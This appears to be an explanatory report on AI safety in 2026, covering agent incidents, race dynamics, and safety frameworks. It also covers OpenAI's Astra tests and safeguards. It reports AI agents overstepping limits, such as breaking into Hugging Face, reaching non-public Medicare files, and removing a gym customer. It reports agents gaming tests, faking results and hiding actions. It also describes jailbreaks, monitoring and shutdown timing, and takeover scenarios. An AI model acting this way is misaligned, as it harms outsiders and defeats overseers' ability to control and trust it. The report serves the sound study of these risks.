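Human mistakes contributed to most of these events. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026), a science news service, warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way for institutions to avoid responsibility. But a misconfigured network only explains how an agent could reach a stranger's computer, not why it would continue after recognising where it was.

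Agents had also acted against their users' intentions before July. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from May 2026, documented 44 such incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder. Some agents faked results, and some tried to hide what they had done. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one company, but its rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

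### What a test with reduced safeguards can show

OpenAI ran the tests without many of the protections it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure what its models could do. The models lacked the usual instructions and automatic reviews, and chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover the tests. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal set-up, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

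This makes the incident direct evidence about half of the claim under examination, namely what advanced AI does without structured safety measures. OpenAI had guardrails, including isolated computers and a published safety framework, but it had not extended its strongest ones to internal tests. With only partial protection in place, capable agents attacked outsiders on their own initiative, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

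The incident is weaker evidence about the AI systems that people ordinarily use, because few customers ask for the solution to an impossible hacking problem and pay for days of computing. However, OpenAI measured the hundredfold reduction itself, after the incident, on the test that had gone wrong. Also, if a company runs a hundred times as many agents for customers as it does in tests, a hundredfold lower rate produces the same number of incidents.

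Two smaller cases show that agents can overstep without being invited to hack. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached both public and non-public files. Its task was health research, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). In the second case, discussed by Australia's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), an AI assistant reportedly booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

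Losing a place in a gym class is a trivial harm, but as at Hugging Face, the agent achieved the result by means nobody had approved. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, worries about what happens when such assistants exchange messages. OpenAI's agents left instructions that changed what other agents did. If one personal assistant could do the same to another by email, harmful instructions might spread like a computer worm, even though each assistant ran on a separate machine.

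### From cheating on a test to taking over the internet

Amodei starts from the Hugging Face incident and imagines a swarm of agents with the same degree of misalignment but greater ability. He forecasts that such a swarm might take over the internet with a botnet between about March and September 2027.

The claim about ability is plausible. In a few days, agents using a research model combined several previously unknown flaws and spread through Hugging Face's systems. A flaw in software as common as PHP could expose a great many sites to attack at once. But the internet runs on many kinds of software, and its defenders also have AI. Hugging Face used AI to help detect the intrusion and shut the agents out within days of the first break-in.

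A swarm would also have trouble holding on to what it had taken. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers. On 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs, and the attack lost its main coordinators. Most hijacked computers could not run a frontier model, so a lasting swarm would have to copy the model to a data centre or stay hidden on its developer's machines. But it could leave behind ordinary malicious software that kept working after the agents had gone.

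The largest gap in the extrapolation concerns aims, because cheating on a test has a natural end and seizing lasting power does not. The usual argument for connecting the two is that access, money and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek them whatever its task. The incident offers some support for this. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators analysed, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, beyond what their own problem required. Some agents also arranged for information to reach the others after their own runs had ended.

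Other evidence points towards narrower aims. PHASEONE[big] had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest in the attack when agents found no connection. A system that valued power for its own sake would have had good reason to keep its access to a company that serves much of the AI industry. The agents in this incident were trying to pass a test, and Amodei's forecast assumes that the level of misalignment stays the same.

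However, agents can cause great damage without seeking power. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents brought down one of its internal services by sending it too much traffic, which no agent seems to have intended. A more skilled swarm with an equally narrow aim could cause a similar failure, with people's lives at stake, if it searched hospital or power-grid computers for something it needed. Such an accident could meet California's threshold. To cause human extinction, a swarm would almost certainly have to keep resisting people's efforts to stop it, and the July agents did very little of that.

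Some researchers worry more about a slower route that stays inside an AI company. Agents might hide a few unauthorised copies of themselves on its machines, weaken the systems that look for them, and then gain influence as staff delegate more of the work of building new models to them. The administrator rights that agents obtained at OpenAI make the start of this scenario more plausible. Each later step requires patience and sustained deception of humans, and investigators saw little of either in July.

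### Where experts disagree

According to the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. Part of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up its own development.

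Experts also disagree about whether capable systems would ever turn against the people in charge of them, and whether those people would notice in time. The incidents of 2026 give strong reason to reconsider any doubt that agents would attack outsiders without being told to, or cooperate on a large scale without permission. They also give strong reason to reconsider the assumption that a leading developer would notice such an attack at once. But the facts of the Hugging Face attack are consistent with doubt that AI systems will form lasting aims of their own.

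Better evidence on that point would come from watching what agents do once cheating no longer helps them. If they gave up their access when the test ended, the July attack would look like an extreme case of reward hacking. If they tried to keep it and hid this from their developer, the case for existential risk would become much stronger. This experiment is hard to run because an agent that recognised it as a test might give up its access for that reason alone.

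## Why developers may not supply enough safety on their own

The guardrails that OpenAI left out of the tests behind the Hugging Face attack have drawbacks for developers. Monitoring takes computing power, isolating agents slows research, and delaying a release gives customers time to switch to a competitor. A company can therefore understand a danger, know how to reduce it, and still decide that the precaution is not worth it.

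There are two economic reasons to expect AI developers to take too few precautions. A developer pays the full cost of a precaution but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $50 billion on a measure that lowers the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by one percentage point. To the world, the measure is worth 1 per cent of $20 trillion, or $200 billion, which is four times its price. But shareholders can lose no more than the $1 trillion their company is worth, so the measure is worth at most 1 per cent of that, or $10 billion, to them, and they are better off without it. The managers would suffer in the disaster like everyone else, which may well influence them, but most of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the company's budget.

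### A race between two companies

Competition can lead companies to rush even when rushing could cause a disaster that would ruin them too. In an example with invented numbers, companies A and B compete for $100 billion of profit. If both rush or neither does, each gets half. If only one rushes, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. Each company that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both businesses. The table gives the expected profits in billions of dollars.

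| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 18, B 72 |
| A rushes | A 72, B 18 | A 40, B 40 |

A lone rusher, for example, expects 80 × 0.9 = 72. Whether B is careful or rushes, A expects 22 more by rushing than by being careful. B is in the same position, so both companies rush and expect 40 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here even though both companies know about the risk and care about it, and the table leaves out the harm to everybody else.

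Different payoffs can make caution stable, meaning that neither company gains by abandoning it alone.

| What changes | If the rival is careful | If the rival rushes | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Caution 50, rushing 72 | Caution 18, rushing 40 | Both rush |
| A company that rushes must buy insurance for 25 | Caution 50, rushing 47 | Caution 18, rushing 15 | Both careful |
| Customers avoid a lone rusher, which gets only 55 of the 100 | Caution 50, rushing 49.5 | Caution 40.5, rushing 40 | Both careful |
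| One rusher creates a 40% risk of disaster, and two create 45% | Caution 50, rushing 48 | Caution 12, rushing 27.5 | Both careful, or both rush |

Ordinary liability law would change nothing in this example, because the disaster would bankrupt the company before anybody sued. Compulsory insurance works better because the company pays in advance. Any premium above $22 billion would be enough, and an insurer covering $220 billion of damage would have to charge that much for 10 percentage points of extra risk. Liability is more useful for harms that a company can survive and pay for. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety on its own.

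Reputation works in the example only if it cuts the rusher's share of the profit from 80 per cent to below about 56. Amodei believes that such forces are strong, and calls them a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers it a poor trade-off, since rivals have to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety, and he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

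Fear of a shared disaster has a less certain effect. In the last row of the table, a company that trusts its rival to be careful has good reason to be careful too. But if the rival rushes, most of the danger already exists, and being careful mainly reduces the company's own profit. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends largely on whether the companies believe each other's promises.

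### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a more general model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. Disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

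Suppose there are two teams, both know who is ahead, and the leader's advantage is Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.1, the leader can maintain complete safety. If enmity rises to 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80 per cent. Close races and bitter ones are therefore the most dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also found that additional teams can raise the risk. Better information about capabilities can raise it too, because teams that know the race is close have reason to cut safety further.

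AI companies are in a close race. Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American developers at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). AI companies also publish test results for nearly every model, so everyone has a fair idea of who is ahead.

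The model leaves out some reasons for hope. It has a single race with a single winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can respond if a rival breaks an understanding. This repetition can make caution stable even with the payoffs in the first table, provided each company can see what the other is doing, which is difficult in AI. According to *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous.

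### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of these ideas because in it the company promised to restrain itself whether or not anyone else did. The policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to put the required safeguards in place. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

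The promise always had an exception. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception considerably in version 2.0, making the promise conditional on what competitors did. Under a footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

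In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In the same month it made what it called a minor revision to the accompanying security standard, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from those it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations now include protecting model weights from theft by hostile states.

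Anthropic's main argument concerns collective action. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company says that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". It argues that the least careful developers would set the pace, and that Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

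Anthropic (2026) also described what had gone wrong with the old policy when it announced the change. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed one, and governments moved slowly. The policy might also have eventually required safeguards that no company could build alone. RAND considers the highest level of security for model weights currently impossible and thinks it would probably require help from national security agencies.

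The argument is reasonable, but almost any company can use it. A developer only has to believe that it is more responsible than its rivals, and probably every chief executive believes this. If all of them accept the argument, nobody slows down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, thinking that a rival's victory would be bad for the world has the same effect as enmity, because it gives a team a reason to cut its own safety to win.

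A promise that a company can withdraw may still change the company's behaviour while it is in force. Anthropic says that the need to comply with its old policy pushed it to build better filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### The policy since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it stated that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Any company has that freedom, so the statement commits Anthropic to nothing. Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes part in governing the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as taking effect on 8 July.

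Some of the new, softer goals have produced results. In February, Anthropic aimed to match the combined success of all the outsiders in its reward programme at finding ways round its filters against biological and chemical weapons. It was only moderately confident of doing so by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October. This is evidence that a company can make progress on safety without a binding promise, at least when the work doesn't require it to give up its lead.

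*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, but it did have to pursue goals such as keeping central records of important development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic had also listed more demanding measures for the industry, but said that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

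### A mixed verdict and a loss of trust

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report that calls the risk too high while justifying a release would attract much less attention. They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and adds more if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

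Williams and Freund note in Anthropic's favour that it did not lower any safeguard already in place. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which cover some models used only inside the company, and promised to make a significant effort to match more effective safeguards at other companies if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest admission to a promise that Anthropic would have broken later. But they worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the extra openness, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself.

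The August risk report illustrates that last concern. As Zinner recounts, Anthropic wrote that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, the level that matters for the threshold. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but a reader of the public version could not have known how close the factor was to 2. The public learned this because Anthropic had let METR, an outside organization, check the report.

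Other critics were less forgiving. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though it was right to admit that it would not keep them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that they were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Ruben Bloom saw a pattern in which employees gave assurances in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI, then pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy after the company abandoned that position.

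Habryka, one of the critics, calls Anthropic's old policy unworkable and supports abandoning it, but wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Sam Bowman of Anthropic conceded that the company had misjudged how much governments and competitors would cooperate, but argued that the new commitments still matter because outsiders can verify more of them.

This loss of trust matters because, in the last row of the table of changed payoffs, companies stay careful only if they expect their rivals to do so too. A company that has withdrawn one promise under competitive pressure will find it harder to persuade rivals or governments that it will keep the next one.

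### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table also includes the companies' grades for existential safety, their weakest of the six areas assessed.

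| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Since the previous index, in winter 2025, Meta's overall grade had risen while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen.

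The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk from AI, so it is not a neutral examiner. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers also relied largely on what companies disclose. All three companies that failed overall did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect the missing responses. Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need.

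The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend much on the reviewers' opinions, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. The grades also fit the pattern we would expect from the payoff tables. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information, which outsiders can easily see and which reduces its lead only slightly. It did much worse on existential safety, where adequate measures might require it to hold back a profitable model.

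### Restraint after the summer of 2026

Companies did slow down several times in the second half of 2026. After Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations. It also stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its work over safety concerns.

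In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

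This is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always overrides safety. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch planned for the following month, and no law required it to hold the model back because of those results. But it also had a commercial reason to hold it back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so this kind of misalignment makes a product worse as well as more dangerous.

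Developers have less commercial reason to make their products trustworthy when the harm falls on people or organizations that aren't their customers. A model that would help a terrorist make a weapon can still be an excellent product for everyone else. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI's test team that it could cancel in protest. So a company with a good reputation among its customers may still take too little care in its own laboratory.

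In November, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. This decision is harder to explain by what customers want. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one caused the delay. If Anthropic's lead is three months, a six-week delay equals nearly half of it.

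The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and began moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The pause mainly protects people outside the company. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving later ones.

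Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is some evidence against the idea that shareholders will not tolerate caution, but a single day's trading, eleven days after the company joined the stock market, shows little about how investors would react to a longer delay.

The restraint still seems to depend heavily on recent scares. The public did not yet know of any attack like the one on Hugging Face when Anthropic dropped its promise in February, or when the Future of Life Institute found that three other companies had weakened theirs. Most of the pauses came within weeks of the July disclosures. No single incident caused the November delay, but it followed Amodei's September essay, which took the Hugging Face attack as its starting point. Anthropic showed some restraint before July, when it withheld its most powerful model from the public earlier in the year,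 but it later released that model, as The Next Web recounts.

Companies are sensible to respond to scares, but safety that depends on scares will be weakest after a long quiet period, when capabilities may have grown a great deal. It also offers no protection if the first warning is itself a catastrophe. The pauses came from the two companies at the top of the index, and their restraint does not slow a less careful developer and could even help it catch up.

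Voluntary plans can also change quickly in either direction. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that, based on its share prospectus, the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic slowed down alone. In the post on version 3.0, Mowshowitz had promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The November delay comes closer to that than anything before it, but Anthropic could end it at any time without breaking its policy.

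## Capability thresholds, tests and the safeguards they trigger

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several times in 2026, but mostly after something had gone wrong. A safety framework is supposed to make a company respond to a test result instead of an accident. Most frameworks centre on much the same procedure, and the table shows how OpenAI follows it under its Preparedness Framework.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides |
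|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a route to catastrophe | Knowledge of past attacks and accidents | Detailed scenarios | Staff, with advice from outside experts |
| Choose an ability that would open the route | The obstacles that stop attackers today | An ability to track | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group |
| Set thresholds | The harm each level of ability could cause | A High and a Critical level, defined in words | Leadership, when it adopts the framework |
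| Test the model | The model, sometimes without its usual refusals | Scores, expert opinions and a report on capabilities | Staff and outside testers; the advisory group reviews the report |
| Apply safeguards | The level the model has reached | New protections and a report on how well they work | The advisory group recommends what is needed |
| Decide whether to proceed | Both reports | Release, delay or further work | Leadership |

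The Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads both reports, judges how much risk remains and recommends whether to release the model. Leadership makes the decision, a committee of the board oversees the process, and nobody outside the company and its board votes at any step.

### How OpenAI words its thresholds

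OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes three catastrophic scenarios for cyberattacks: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. All three become easier for someone who can break into well-protected software through flaws that nobody else has found, so OpenAI tests its models for that ability.

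A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two, if it meets either of these conditions, as OpenAI restated them in September 2026:

- Without a person's help, it can find flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.
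- Given only "a high level desired goal", it can plan and carry out a complete cyberattack of a new kind against hardened targets.

OpenAI will not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, safeguards must also meet that standard during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, which shows why requiring safeguards before release makes sense.

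In biology, OpenAI's High level covers models that could help a novice make a known pathogen, and its Critical level covers models that could help an expert make a new one. Anthropic has two similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could help people with basic technical training obtain known weapons, and the higher one covers novel weapons. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready.

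Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version dates from September 2025, it also sets alert thresholds, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. This is sensible, because a company that tests only every few months could otherwise discover that a model had reached the critical level some time ago.

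### The evidence on Astra

A few days of tests first led OpenAI to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule this out. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to do so.

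Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. OpenAI distrusted this result because Astra might have read about the flaws during training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different published one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

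The best evidence comes from longer tests on real software. OpenAI's security experts set Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system. They supervised the work but could not offer ideas or steer the research, and Astra could direct up to 64 subordinate agents. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took 12 more hours. In the operating system test, Astra gained full control within 12 hours.

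Irregular, which also runs tests for Anthropic and Meta, evaluated Astra separately. The table combines Irregular's results with those from two tests OpenAI ran.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code (OpenAI, best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software like that used in OpenAI's own systems (OpenAI) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
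| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular) | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| The hardest tasks in that set (Irregular) | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attacks with many stages (Irregular, solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and a cloud database. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra defeat hardened software. The results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different and OpenAI may have given the model more time and more assistants. But they leave some doubt about whether Astra can break into "many" hardened systems, as the threshold requires. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, although a narrower one would have avoided delay and expense.

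### Safeguards and their costs

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after designating the model as Critical. The company had already begun to strengthen its safeguards on 7 August, when it paused any work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. If it had waited for a definite finding, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls.

OpenAI also paused some training. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it announced the designation.

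At the Critical level, OpenAI has to guard against people misusing the model and harmful actions the model takes on its own. No single safeguard covers both, so the company uses several layers.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the safeguard closest to the user. OpenAI tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the jailbreaks meant to obtain help with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had developed the prompts against its earlier models.

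Refusal alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, 20 attempts would give the attacker an 83 per cent chance of at least one answer. If a separate filter then blocked 90 per cent of the answers that got through, the attacker's chance over 20 attempts would fall to 16 per cent. The filter helps much less if the same prompts fool both layers. OpenAI tries to prevent this in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its filters.

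The filters first use a fast program to check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model determines whether to block the answer. Other detectors look for patterns in Astra's internal activity that often come before harmful output. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user until another check has finished.

Filters also block people with good reasons to ask. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol, but also 4.7 per cent of harmless ones, up from 1 per cent. Suppose one biology question in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 questions, the safeguards would correctly block about 83 and wrongly block nearly 4,700. Everyday questions are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in SecureBio's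 test, so the number of mistakes may be much lower, but most of the people a filter blocks are still likely to be innocent.

Restricted access is a partial remedy. OpenAI lets verified security specialists use more of Astra's abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue, because people who repair software often need to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. Of the test tasks that involved writing such demonstrations, Astra completed 2.4 per cent with ordinary access and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI still monitors these users, since an attacker might steal a trusted person's account.

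If training fails to align a model, monitoring is the main protection. Detectors examine Astra's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which check the agent's chain of thought and actions. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models and every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

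OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights. Monitoring therefore makes up about a sixth of the combined cost. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because the estimate excludes unmonitored work and the part of training that adjusts the weights. The cost varies a great deal between tasks, but it is still a large recurring expense, and a rival that skipped the monitoring could spend the money on training.

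All the other safeguards depend on keeping the model's weights secure, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters or monitors. OpenAI encrypts the saved versions of Astra, limits who can access them and restricts the data that can leave its systems.

The last layer is emergency shutdown. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. If monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically.

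When a person has to order a shutdown, the decision takes far longer than the shutdown itself. OpenAI said in August that it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something suspicious. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and must pause the work if they can't. The July agents carried out nearly 300 actions an hour against Hugging Face. At that rate, agents could take about 300 more actions before staff gave the order, and only about three afterwards. Automatic stops avoid most of this delay but interrupt more legitimate work. Axios reported that Astra's monitors might pause long tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

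### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI's leadership decided, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, that these safeguards were sufficient. The group had an internal report, which is not public because some of its contents could help attackers. The system card summarizes it.

Much of the evidence in that summary comes from red-teaming, in which people or AI systems try to break the safeguards before attackers do. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used as much computation as a single A100 chip running for nearly 23 years. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks will probably always exist, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

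OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat the behaviour of the July agents. It simulated the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

This is a large improvement, but a model can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If a model fails each test with probability p and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. That stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 3/n. So after 300 tests without a failure, a true failure rate of nearly 1 per cent would still be quite possible, and at that rate a million similar tasks would produce almost 10,000 failures. OpenAI revised the system card six days after the launch to add that "the absence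 of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements for release if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to announce any such change and to check that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Those conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them, when it had a strong commercial reason to conclude that it had.

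### What tests can miss

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is usually good evidence that a model has the ability, provided it did not cheat or remember the answers, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, given it too little time or failed to supply the right tools. Astra needed 41 hours to break the official version of the browser, so a test that ended after a day would have missed this.

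Developers reduce this problem by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained not to refuse. OpenAI used one in several of its biology tests. Testing this version rules out refusals as the cause of a low score, but not other causes.

One biology test shows how hard it can be to interpret a score. Each problem offered five proteins designed to attach to the same target, only one of which worked. OpenAI did not tell the model how many were correct, but some earlier versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test software containing "single_true". The finished Astra scored zero, below Sol's 7.6 per cent. Picking one protein at random would score about 20 per cent, so Astra's zero seems to reflect how it answered as well as its knowledge of proteins. OpenAI has retired the test.

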